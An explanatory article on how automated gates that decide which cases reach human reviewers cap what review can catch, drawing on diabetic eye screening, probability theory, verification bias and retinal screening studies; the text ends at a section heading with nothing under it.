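# Human review of automated decisions, and how it is limited by what reaches the reviewer

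## What human review is, and where information can be lost before it

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks, approves or corrects what a computer system decides or proposes. Hospitals, public offices and software companies rely on this review to catch the system's errors. But another automated step often comes before the review and determines which cases the person sees or what the person learns about them.

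Diabetic eye screening in Scotland is an example. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, causes no early symptoms, so the health service invites everyone aged 12 or over with diabetes to have their retinas photographed. Software called iGradingM sorts the photographs first. According to *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an evidence review for the UK National Screening Committee, human graders receive only the image sets that the software marks as diseased or ungradable. Everyone else gets a normal result and an invitation to come back in a year or two. WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020) puts that group at about 40% of patients.

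The public description of the service is different. NHS National Services Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening (DES)* (2026), a web page from February, tells patients that "a specially trained health professional" reviews the photographs, and it doesn't mention software. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Diabetic eye screening* (2026), the national standards from the same month, says patients "can be confident" that appropriately trained staff have reviewed and assessed their results. The standards mention image grading software only as something that health boards must buy and maintain properly. Both documents promise review by a person, though not necessarily a doctor. For roughly two patients in five, that promise holds only if checking the software counts as reviewing the result.

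According to the WHO account, the programme monitors the software's output continuously and twice a year gives it the same test as the human graders, on up to 100 images. Outside these checks, nobody looks at the photographs of patients the software has classed as normal.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human review often distinguish between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements. In the first, a person looks at the system's output before anything happens and decides whether and how to use it. In the second, the system acts first, and a person either checks afterwards or watches and steps in when something looks wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms roughly this way for hospitals. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which follows European Union guidelines from 2019,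 puts more emphasis on live monitoring in its description of human-on-the-loop review.

The law professor Nicholson Price illustrated the term "human in the loop" for Michigan Law with a patient who photographs a mark on their arm and is told by an AI system that it is precancerous. No human is in the loop unless someone, such as a dermatologist, has to confirm the finding. Price called adding a person "a real go-to fix" for an algorithm's problems, whether bias, error or unkindness. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) treats this reflex as a trap for policymakers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) applies the term to everything from trivial monitoring to a single action at the end of a process to close interaction throughout.

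Scottish eye screening fits both labels, because a human is in the loop for photographs that reach a grader and at most on the loop for the rest. It is therefore more useful to ask how a given case moves through the system than to classify the whole system, and doing so requires three more terms. An automated gate is the automated step that decides which cases, or what information about them, reach a human reviewer. A withheld case is one that the gate settles without sending it to a person. The signal is everything the reviewer receives about a case, including the fact that it arrived. For example, a Scottish grader who opens a set of images already knows that the software either suspected disease or could not read them.

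### Four arrangements

In the most familiar arrangement, the reviewer sees every case along with the AI's advice. For example, a radiologist reads every chest radiograph, and software marks spots that might be lung cancer. The marks become part of the information the radiologist uses, and they can mislead as well as help. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician in this position "the final filter", and also uses the phrase for clinicians who respond to sepsis warnings or approve drafted messages. How well the phrase fits depends on how many filters come before the clinician.

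The AI may instead withhold cases, as in Scotland. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, describe the simplest version, called negative screening. If the software classifies an image as negative, that classification is final and no ophthalmologist sees the image. The ophthalmologist alone decides on images the software classifies as positive. The UK NSC review distinguishes two positions for the software in a programme with several levels of human graders. As a filter, it comes before the first grader. As a primary grader, it replaces that person, so the images it passes on go straight to the second level and get one fewer human reading.

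Gates of this kind also appear outside medicine. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design for software built from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. A request for human review goes to an orchestrator, the component that coordinates the agents, which determines whether the request reaches a human. The requests are filtered because, the paper warns, too many approval requests degrade the quality of review.

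In another arrangement, the AI drafts or summarises and a person approves. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of a clinician who checks an AI-written reply to a patient's message before it is sent. The clinician reviews every case, but if they work from the draft or from a summary of the record, the software has selected what they see.

In the most cautious arrangement, people still see every case and the AI only adds alerts. On a hospital ward, for example, nurses and doctors continue to see every patient, while a program estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating and raises an alert for some. If the program fails to raise an alert, the patient is no worse off than without the program, provided that staff keep up their own rounds. If staff start waiting for alerts instead, the alerts determine which patients they check.

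Ranking a queue can have a similar effect. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a humanitarian aid system that ranks households and assembles a list for human review. The system "may not reject anyone on its own", a real restriction that the Scottish software lacks. But the rule protects every household only if staff review the whole list. If the list holds 5,000 households and staff have time for 1,000, the ranking effectively excludes the other 4,000, even though the system has not formally rejected them.

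### Three ways for an error to get through

The simplest failure is that a case never reaches the reviewer, so the reviewer's skill can't affect the outcome. When the withheld case is harmful or diseased, the failure is called a gate miss.

A case can also reach the reviewer without the information that would reveal the error. Suppose a patient writes a long message asking for a repeat prescription and mentions halfway through that climbing stairs now makes her chest hurt. The AI's summary includes the prescription request but omits the chest pain. A clinician reads the summary and approves a reply, so the case counts as reviewed even though the clinician never saw the symptom. Information can also be lost before software is involved. Screeners in Scotland photograph one field of each retina, while those in England photograph two, and damage outside the photographed area reaches neither the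 software nor the grader.

Finally, the reviewer may have all the information needed and still make the wrong decision because of haste, tiredness or automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

A reviewer miss is a harmful case that reaches the reviewer and is wrongly let through. The reviewer may have overlooked the information needed to catch the error or never received it, and a count of misses alone mixes the two. One way to tell them apart is to give the same signal, and nothing more, to a competent colleague with plenty of time. If the colleague cannot find the error either, information was missing.

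*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software that AI models build, defend and test, makes much the same distinction in its conditions for effective review. It lists information as a separate condition, which an organisation checks by auditing decision records for missing fields. To check competence and vigilance, the organisation plants known faults and counts how many the reviewer catches. The paper also lists time separately, though time is harder to classify. If the decisive line is on page 140 of a patient's record and the reviewer has three minutes, the information has technically reached the reviewer, but it seems harsh to blame them for missing it.

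The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Training and rest help a reviewer who overlooks things, but they don't help the clinician with the defective summary, who needs the original message, or a withheld case, which needs a different gate or a way around it.

### Counting what the gate withholds

Four quantities determine how many cases are missed. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly diseased or harmful. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that a test, person or system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy or harmless cases that it does not flag. Most software of this kind computes a score for each case, and the threshold is the chosen score above which the gate sends a case to a person.

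Prevalence depends on what counts as disease. According to the UK NSC review, 33.8% of people with diabetes in the UK had some form of retinopathy in 2017, and 12.3% had sight-threatening retinopathy. The table shows the results of a hypothetical gate at two thresholds for 1,000 people, of whom 120 (12.3%, rounded) have sight-threatening retinopathy. "Healthy" here means free of sight-threatening retinopathy.

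| | People | Low threshold: sent to a person | Low threshold: withheld | High threshold: sent to a person | High threshold: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 120 | 114 | 6 | 108 | 12 |
| Healthy | 880 | 440 | 440 | 220 | 660 |
| Total | 1,000 | 554 | 446 | 328 | 672 |

At the low threshold, the gate catches 114 of the 120 diseased people, a sensitivity of 95%, and correctly lets through 440 of the 880 healthy ones, a specificity of 50%. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity to 90% and increases specificity to 75%. The graders then have 226 fewer cases to read, but the gate misses twelve diseased people instead of six.

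Overall accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is 55% at the low threshold and 77% at the high one. It is a poor guide here because a gate that withheld everybody would score 88% without catching anyone.

Prevalence affects how reassuring a normal result is. At the low threshold, about one in 74 people whose cases are withheld from review has the disease. If the same gate is used in a population where only 12 people in 1,000 have the disease, the figure falls to about one in 820 because there is less disease to miss, even though the gate is no better.

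Whoever chooses the threshold decides, before any reviewer starts work, how many diseased people will go unseen. Park and colleagues used thresholds selected on a separate set of images to aim for a sensitivity of 0.99, and fixed them before their analysis began. This is sound practice, but a threshold that meets the target on one set of images may miss it with other cameras or other patients.

### The claim and what it leaves open

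In its strong form, the claim to test is this:

Even an expert, careful human reviewer with enough time cannot reopen a harmful case that the gate has closed or correct an error that the signal does not show.

Park and colleagues say this of their own design, in which no later human reading could catch a diseased eye that the software had passed as normal. Others make weaker claims. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on assurance for AI in public services, says that oversight depends "partly" on which outputs reach reviewers, but the experiment behind that remark did not observe any reviewers. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) holds that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on its design and implementation. Few would dispute that, but the stronger claim is the one with consequences, especially for laws that require effective human oversight.

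A case that the gate stops may still reach a person through an independent channel, a route that does not pass the gate. Healthcare Improvement Scotland requires that people with a normal result be advised to see an optometrist every year, or sooner if their eyesight changes. The optometrist may well find what the software missed. The next screening appointment is a weaker safeguard because its photographs go through the same gate.

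Even if the claim is true, it leaves three questions open. The first is how much is lost. A gate that misses six diseased people in 1,000 has the same structure as one that misses sixty, but it might be acceptable when the other is not.

Whether review behind a gate is better depends on the alternative, which is rarely a perfect reader who looks at everything. In England, a human grader reads every set of images, and a second grader then sees the abnormal ones and a random 10% of the normal ones. The first grader therefore acts as a gate, since up to 90% of the sets they call normal never reach another person. The UK NSC (2026) does not currently recommend automated grading; its consultation on the newer evidence closed in August 2026. Elsewhere, the alternative may be no specialist at all. As Price told Michigan Law, a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if it needs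 an ophthalmologist to double-check it.

If the gate passes a patient who has the disease, the records look the same as a healthy patient's, with a normal result, a letter and a date for the next appointment. The miss is discovered only if the patient comes in with symptoms, a later examination finds the disease, or someone reads a sample of the withheld cases. England's random 10% is such a sample. A 2024 proposal to replace the first grader there with software would keep the sample, and the UK NSC review suggests enlarging it, at least for a while.

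## The theory: why the gate sets a ceiling on what review can catch

The claim that a reviewer cannot reopen a case the gate has closed rests on a rule of elementary probability. A workflow catches a harmful case only if the gate sends it to a person and the person then recognises the harm. The chance that both happen is a product:

workflow sensitivity = P(gate sends the case, given that it is harmful) × P(reviewer catches it, given that it is harmful and has arrived)

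The first factor is the gate's sensitivity, and the second is the reviewer's catch rate. Because the catch rate can't exceed 1, the workflow's sensitivity can't exceed the gate's. This limit holds however the software works and however good the reviewer is, as long as harmful cases can reach a person only through the gate.

The table applies the rule to 1,000 harmful cases.

| Gate's sensitivity | Review | Harmful cases caught |
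|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | One reviewer with a catch rate of 0.95 | 855 |
| 0.90 | Two independent reviewers, each at 0.95 | about 898 |
| 0.90 | A perfect reviewer | 900 |
| 0.95 | One reviewer with a catch rate of 0.95 | about 902 |

With the gate at 0.90, 900 of 1,000 cases reach review, and a single reviewer overlooks 45 of them. A second reviewer finds all but about two of those, bringing the total caught to about 898. More reviewers could catch at most those two, while the other 100 cases never reach review. Raising the gate to 0.95 and keeping one reviewer would catch about 902 cases, more than even perfect review could catch at 0.90. The estimate of 898 is optimistic, because two people with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

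Medical statisticians call this arrangement series testing. In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024) analyse a version, sometimes called the "believe-the-negative rule", in which the second test takes place only if the first is positive, and a person counts as ill only if both are positive. They show that the combined sensitivity is never higher than that of either test, so a reviewer behind a gate can't raise sensitivity. If every alarm from the gate led straight to treatment, the workflow would catch 900 cases. The reviewer's mistakes reduce that to 855.

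The reviewer does improve specificity. In the hypothetical eye-screening gate described earlier, the low threshold sent 440 of 880 healthy people to a grader. If the grader correctly clears 95% of them, 22 false alarms remain and specificity rises from 50% to 97.5%. This spares many people needless treatment but does not protect against missed disease.

With an independent channel, by contrast, a positive result from either route is enough. Suppose patients' complaints reveal 40% of the harmful cases that the gate or the reviewer missed. The total caught rises from 855 to 913. This exceeds the ceiling of 900, which applies only to the route through the gate.

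### When the gate and the reader miss the same cases

A reviewer's catch rate depends on which harmful cases the gate removes, so it can change from one gate to the next. Suppose a reviewer catches 800 of 1,000 harmful cases when reading everything. The same reviewer then works behind a gate with a sensitivity of 0.90 and judges each case that gets through as before.

| Which 100 harmful cases the gate withholds | Caught behind the gate | Catch rate | Lost because of the gate |
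|---|---|---|---|
| Only cases the reader would miss anyway | 800 | 0.89 | 0 |
| A random selection | 720 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Only cases the reader would have caught | 700 | 0.78 | 100 |

All three gates have the same sensitivity, but one withholds no harmful cases that the reader would have caught, while another withholds 100. A gate reduces the number of harmful cases that review catches by this amount. The amount can't be calculated from the gate's sensitivity and the reader's sensitivity if different studies measured them.

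Statisticians express the overlap as a covariance, a measure of how far two things vary together. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a veterinary study of tests for a bowel infection in sheep, gives the share of infected animals that both tests catch as the product of the two sensitivities plus the covariance. The covariances for the gates in the table are 0.08, zero and −0.02. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* considers the extreme case of two tests that always disagree. They catch nobody if a diagnosis requires both to be positive, and everyone if either is enough.

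Overlap also affects what a high catch rate means. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people the first has called positive and less sensitive among those it has called negative. The reader with a catch rate of 0.89 does better than the one with 0.78 only because the gate has removed the hardest cases. If that reader reviewed everything the gate withheld, they would find none of the 100 harmful cases there.

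Real gates can differ in this way from one disease to another. In a Korean study, Park and colleagues applied the software's decisions to readings that specialists had already made, so the readers' behaviour stayed fixed, as it does in the table. None of the three readers lost sensitivity for blocked retinal veins, so the software withheld no image of that condition that a reader had correctly identified. For diabetic retinopathy, average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%.

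Average error rates can also mislead a developer about where to improve a gate. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models software that marks suspicious features on mammograms. The software is an aid rather than a gate, since readers still examine every film. In the paper's invented but realistic example, 90% of cancers are easy to find and 10% are difficult. The software fails to mark 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the software marks them and 18% when it doesn't. For difficult cancers, the figures are 40% and 90%.

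With these figures, readers miss 189 cancers in 1,000. Strigini and colleagues then compared two ways to improve the software. Cutting its failures on easy cancers tenfold barely changes the total, because readers find most of those without help. The same cut on difficult cancers reduces the total more, even though they are rare.

Suppose the hospital turns the aid into a gate, so that readers see only the films the software marks, and they treat those films as before. Extending the calculation to this case gives the bottom row of this table.

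| Cancers missed per 1,000 | Software as it is | Ten times fewer failures on easy cancers | Ten times fewer failures on difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader sees every film, with marks | 189 | 187 | 171 |
| Reader sees only marked films | 245 | 196 | 223 |

The gate adds 56 missed cancers, 52 of them easy. The software rarely misses easy cancers, but they are common, and a reader would usually have spotted the ones it misses. The gate therefore benefits most from better performance on easy cancers, which hardly mattered for the aid. A company that tuned its software as an aid and then sold it as a gate would have worked on the wrong cases.

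### What a smaller queue does for the reader

The analysis so far assumes that the reader judges each case the same way with or without the gate. In practice, a gate changes the reader's working conditions by shortening the queue and raising the share of patients in it who have the disease. In the eye-screening example, 12% of all patients had sight-threatening disease, compared with 21% of those sent to a grader at the low threshold and 33% at the high one.

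People find rare things less reliably than common ones. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in an urban hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in routine work than in the session. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%.

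Rarity doesn't always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a search for lesions in which it did not, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Strigini and colleagues put the share of screened women with cancer at under 1%. A gate that withheld half the films could at most double that share, to under 2%, far below the 50% in the experiment. The hospital result is good evidence that rarity matters, but it probably overstates the benefit of the richer queue that most gates would produce.

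A shorter queue can also give the reader more time per case. If a department has 1,000 minutes for 1,000 cases and the gate withholds half the cases, the reader can spend two minutes on each remaining case instead of one. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) bases a triage method on this idea. The method separately estimates how likely the algorithm and the doctor are to err on each image, so it need not choose which images to automate by comparing their average accuracy. It then spreads the available human effort over the remaining images. The extra time per case is lost if managers use the saved minutes to cut staff.

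The workflow catches more harmful cases than the unaided reader only if the reader's catch rate on the cases the gate sends exceeds the reader's unaided sensitivity divided by the gate's sensitivity. If those sensitivities are 0.80 and 0.90, the catch rate has to exceed 0.89. Of every 1,000 harmful cases, the gate then sends 900 to the reader. If the extra time and richer queue raise the catch rate to 0.92, the workflow catches 828 of them, compared with 800 for the reader alone.

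A reader who already catches 95% of harmful cases unaided cannot make this improvement, because they would have to catch 106% of the harmful cases that reach them. So a gate can raise the number of harmful cases caught only if it is more sensitive than the person it is meant to help.

### The limit on summaries and drafts

Summaries and drafts can withhold information about a case even when the case reaches the reviewer. The mathematics for this comes from the statistician David Blackwell, whose *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses "experiment" for any source of observations about an unknown state of the world. Experiment A is at least as informative as experiment B if, in every decision problem, A lets the decision-maker achieve every result that B allows. Blackwell proved that this is true whenever someone can produce B's observations from A's alone, perhaps with added randomness.

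Economists call such a step garbling. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) restates the result that garbling can lower the expected payoff of the best decision or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A summary that software writes only from a patient's record is a garbling of that record.

The best rule for deciding from the whole record is at least as good as the best rule for deciding from the summary. Someone with the whole record could produce the same summary and apply the same rule to it, and would do exactly as well. They could also use a different rule that draws on the rest of the record. The data-processing inequality is the counterpart in information theory: processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about its source.

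Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 requests for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and 50 of the patients have a penicillin allergy listed in their records. An AI system writes a short note on each request, but it mentions the allergy for only 40 of them. The clinician now has 960 notes that mention no allergy, ten of which are about allergic patients. If nothing else in the notes sets those ten apart, even the most careful reader can't tell them from the other 950. Approving all 960 requests gives ten allergic people a drug that could harm them, and refusing them all denies treatment to 950 people who could safely take it. The clinician could find the ten by opening all 960 records, but then the notes would have saved no work in checking for allergies.

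Requiring an allergy line in every note can help, because a blank line looks different from "no known allergies" and the clinician can look up just the blanks. But if the software wrongly writes "no known allergies" instead of leaving the line blank, the clinician still can't see the error.

For yes-or-no questions, the limit applies directly to misses and false alarms. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) showed that when the world has only two possible states, these two kinds of error are enough to compare two experiments. So at any given rate of false alarms, the best reader of the summary can't catch more harmful cases than the best reader of the record.

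The same paper gives a general proof of the converse, which Blackwell had established only for two states in 1951. If one source is at least as informative as another for every decision, then the other must be a garbling of it. So if a summary loses any information in the record about the patient's condition, it is worse than the record for some decision. But that may not be the decision at hand. A summary without the allergy might be good enough for booking an eye test. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents Blackwell's ordering as partial, which means that some pairs of summaries cannot be ranked. If one note includes allergies but omits kidney function and another does the reverse, each is better for some prescriptions.

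The theorem has two limits in practice. It compares a summary with its own source, so it doesn't cover software that also draws on data the clinician never sees, such as pharmacy records. It also compares the best possible decision rules, which people don't use. A clinician with three minutes may do better with a good one-page summary than with a 200-page record.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects. It defines the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could get by using it optimally, so no real user can get more. The actual benefit of AI advice is the value it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using it badly. One source of the penalty is double counting, as when a doctor notices an abnormal blood result and then treats an AI alarm triggered by the same result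 as separate confirmation. In the paper's model, when the person and a weak AI draw on partly the same evidence, this mistake can leave the person worse off than with no AI.

A real reviewer can therefore make better decisions with less information. A better layout or more time may also bring the clinician closer to the best decision the notes allow, but neither will restore the ten missing allergies.

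### Why the misses stay out of the statistics

An organisation that wants to know its gate's sensitivity will usually start with its own records, which can give a badly wrong figure. The next table describes 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. To isolate the effect of the gate, we assume that the reviewers make no mistakes.

| | In reality | In the organisation's records |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases sent to a reviewer | 60 | 60 |
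| Harmless cases sent to a reviewer | 940 | 940 |
| Harmful cases withheld | 40 | 0 |
| Gate's sensitivity | 60% | 100% |
| Share of sent cases that are harmful | 6% | 6% |

The gate flagged all 60 of the harmful cases the organisation knows of, because a case is recorded as harmful only after a reviewer has seen it, and reviewers see only flagged cases. This is an extreme case of verification bias. The 6% in the bottom row is still correct, because it covers only cases that somebody checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that a test's predictive values are unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets checked. A dashboard that reports how many alerts were justified can therefore be accurate and still contain no information about misses.

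Verification bias is an old and common problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for verification bias in 1983. It requires checking at least a few of the people with negative results. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008), Cronin and Vickers illustrate it with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

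The correction applies the cancer rate among people who had a biopsy to everyone with the same scan result. If 50 of the 75 people biopsied after an abnormal scan had cancer, then about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans did. If five of the 40 biopsied after a normal scan had cancer, then about 50 of all 400 with normal scans did. The scan therefore found 67 of roughly 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%. The method assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. That assumption fails if, for example, doctors ordered biopsies for some people with normal scans because they had a lump that could be felt.

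The correction also depends on very few cases. If the biopsies had found one cancer instead of five among those 40 people, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one more false negative would have reduced to 70%. When nobody checks any withheld cases, as in the table above, the method has nothing to scale up and gives no estimate. The remedy is an unflagged-case audit large enough to find misses that may be very rare.

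Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to check whether it was right. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) discusses judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. A researcher can see whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge released that defendant, because the outcome doesn't exist for those who stayed in jail.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same difficulty while advising a microlending company. When loan officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could tell from repayment records who was right. It had no such records for loans the officers had refused but the AI would have approved. If the officers turned down 200 applicants whom the AI would accept, anywhere from none to all 200 might have defaulted. Lakkaraju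 and colleagues narrowed the uncertainty by comparing the algorithm with the most lenient human decision-makers, whose approvals leave the fewest outcomes hidden. D'Amour describes a newer method that narrows the range further by combining outcomes from both arms of a randomised trial.

An audit can detect disease in a withheld retinal photograph because the evidence is still in the picture. But a refused loan application doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid. To find out, the lender has to approve some loans it would normally refuse.

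### How retraining preserves a blind spot

Developers often improve a gate by retraining it on cases with known answers, and the easiest answers to get are the reviewers' verdicts. In the example with 10,000 cases, that training set contains only the 1,000 cases the gate sent to reviewers. Suppose the 40 harmful cases it withheld are of a kind it can't detect, such as eyes in which old laser scars change the look of the disease. The retrained gate may get better at telling the 60 harmful cases from the 940 harmless ones, but it has no examples of the disease in scarred eyes to learn from.

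The problem could get worse if the developer adds the 9,000 withheld cases to the training data and labels them all harmless. Forty of those labels would be wrong, and the new version would learn from them to classify scarred eyes with disease as normal.

The usual test wouldn't expose the problem if the developer runs it on reviewed cases, because those cases again exclude everything the old gate withheld. The new version might show close to 100% sensitivity and raise fewer false alarms than before. A manager could reasonably trust it more as a result and raise the threshold, which would withhold more cases.

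Statistical adjustment may not solve this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that standard methods for correcting a biased sample often fail here, even when the data include every factor that influenced the original decisions. These methods typically give extra weight to the known cases that most resemble the missing ones. A gate with a fixed threshold never sends reviewers a case that scores below the threshold, so there may be no similar known cases to weight.

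They propose filling some of the gaps with expert judgement, where experts have decided similar cases consistently and the consistency seems to reflect skill. Applying that idea to a gate's own decisions would be a mistake, because software with a fixed threshold is consistent whether it is right or wrong.

The loop can break if a new version recognises some unfamiliar cases because they share features with familiar ones. An independent channel can also supply the missing examples, but only if someone connects a patient's later diagnosis to the photograph the software had called normal and corrects the photograph's label. Checking a random sample of withheld cases supplies these examples more dependably, and the same sample provides a fair test of the new version.

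### What the theory does not settle

The product rule doesn't determine the gate's sensitivity or the reviewer's catch rate, and both vary widely in practice. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, an automated check flagged two of the nine defect patterns that human review had found. With so few patterns, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 55%, but even 55% would be a low ceiling.

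Human reviewers can also be the weak point. *READY or Not* (2026) examines policies that let an AI agent handle some cases and send the rest to people. The study tested different assumed success rates for human review rather than measuring the actual rate. When the assumed rate fell from 0.90 to 0.80, no policy that used the agent could achieve a reliability above 0.775. Of the 496 policies, 311 met their target only by sending every case to a person.

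The rule also doesn't determine where to set the threshold, which depends on what errors cost. In the eye-screening example, moving from the high threshold to the low one gives graders about 38 extra readings for each additional diseased patient. If false alarms cost nothing beyond the reviewer's time, a case is worth sending when the chance that it is harmful, multiplied by the catch rate and the cost of a miss, exceeds the cost of a review. With a review at £5, a miss at £20,000 and a catch rate of 0.95, any case with more than a one in 3,800 chance of harm is worth sending. Follow-up tests for healthy people would raise that minimum chance, and in medicine they can be expensive and unpleasant.

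The two kinds of error may also harm different people. D'Amour notes that a lender bears most of the loss when a borrower defaults, while the applicant suffers most from a wrongful refusal. In a screening programme, a gate saves the health service reading time, but patients live with any disease it misses. A threshold that minimises the service's spending could therefore be higher than the one its patients would choose.

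## Screening studies in which AI decides what a doctor reads

Ordinary records don't show the disease that an AI misses when it decides which cases doctors read. To count these misses, researchers must either have someone review the cases the AI would withhold or follow those patients until missed disease surfaces. Eye and breast screening suit both methods because the images stay on file and many missed cancers cause symptoms within a few years.

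The cheapest design is a simulation, which uses images that doctors have already read to calculate what would have happened if software had removed some of them beforehand. In a paired trial, the same patients go through screening with and without this filtering, and doctors follow up the findings of both. A randomised trial assigns different patients to each strategy and counts how many in each group turn out to have disease that screening missed.

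### Replaying old readings

Park and colleagues used 6,904 photographs of the retina from 2,593 patients at Seoul National University Hospital to simulate negative screening, in which a negative result from the software overrides the specialist's reading. Three retina specialists had already read every photograph independently, without seeing the software's output. The researchers ran the simulation separately for diabetic retinopathy of at least moderate severity, for age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, and for blocked retinal veins.

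With the gate, specialists would have read only 7–8% of the images for retinopathy, about 12% for blocked veins and 14–17% for macular degeneration. But average sensitivity fell by the 3.3 percentage points mentioned earlier for retinopathy, and from 85.7% to 84.5% for macular degeneration.

To judge one specialist, the researchers took the agreement of the other two as the correct answer. A specialist could therefore be right about a diseased image only if all three had called it diseased. For retinopathy, that leaves the same 417 images for each specialist. The published rates give these counts:

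| | Images all three called diseased | Passed by the gate | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 417 | 402 | 96.4% |
| Macular degeneration | 552 | 544 | 98.6% |
| Blocked retinal vein | 305 | 305 | 100% |

The developers had set the thresholds for 99% sensitivity on other images. At that rate, the gate would have withheld about four of the 417 retinopathy images, but it withheld 15. Park and colleagues report a statistically significant fall for each of the three specialists. The same 15 images account for all three falls, so the results are not separate confirmations.

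Those 15 were also images on which three specialists had independently agreed. The researchers excluded images on which the two reference specialists disagreed, which removed 1–2% of images for retinopathy and 6–12% for macular degeneration. These exclusions make the gate look more efficient, because the software would have sent 19.6% of the full set to a specialist for macular degeneration, compared with 14–17% of the agreed images. The exclusions also leave open how the gate treats patients on whom doctors disagree, who are probably the hardest to classify.

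Overall accuracy was a poor guide to the problem. For retinopathy, it fell for one specialist, from 99.5% to 99.3%, but did not fall for the other two. One of those two improved from 98.5% to 98.6% even though their sensitivity fell by three percentage points, because the gate removed enough false alarms to offset the missed disease. For macular degeneration, the gate halved another specialist's false alarms, from 473 to 234.

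The researchers also tested a joint gate, which sent an image to a specialist if the software suspected any of the three diseases. Specialists would then have read 28–30% of the images and missed 12 diseased ones that the gate held back, five with retinopathy and seven with macular degeneration. The joint gate held back far fewer retinopathy images, evidently because the software had often flagged those photographs for another disease.

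The researchers found subtle disease in some of those 12 images, but severe or unusual damage in others. One eye had advanced retinopathy with scar tissue growing on the retina, and another had scars from earlier laser treatment. Three of the seven images labelled as macular degeneration showed damage from severe short-sightedness. The specialists had no box for "other abnormality", so they may have chosen the nearest label. Park and colleagues conclude that the software was often right to find no sign of the disease it was designed to detect.

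This is a better defense of the software than of letting it decide which photographs a doctor reads. A patient with a retina damaged by short-sightedness still needs a doctor to see it, but after a negative result for three diseases, no doctor reads the photograph at all. The same applies to glaucoma, which the software wasn't approved to detect and the study didn't count. A specialist checking the photograph for retinopathy might have noticed it.

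The study comes from a single hospital, and its authors' affiliations include VUNO, which makes the software. Its biggest limitation as a test of a workflow is that the specialists gave their answers before the gate existed, so the study can't show whether a shorter queue would have made them more careful or whether the software's flags would have misled them.

A perfect score in a smaller study can be weak evidence of accuracy. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, software screened 1,051 patients and flagged all 25 who had moderate retinopathy. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%, which would mean missing one in seven patients with moderate retinopathy. Fifteen of the patients the software cleared also lacked a complete check. If mild retinopathy is included, the software missed about 75 of the 185 patients with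 the disease.

A much larger English comparison tested eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from diabetic eye screening in north-east London. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) concludes that such systems could safely select images for human grading, with high sensitivity for medium- and high-risk disease. The Association of Optometrists' *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms for the detection of diabetic eye disease* (2025) reports that the researchers invited 25 companies and eight accepted. The results therefore cover only products whose makers agreed to testing, and the other 17 companies' products may be worse.

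### Two strategies for the same women

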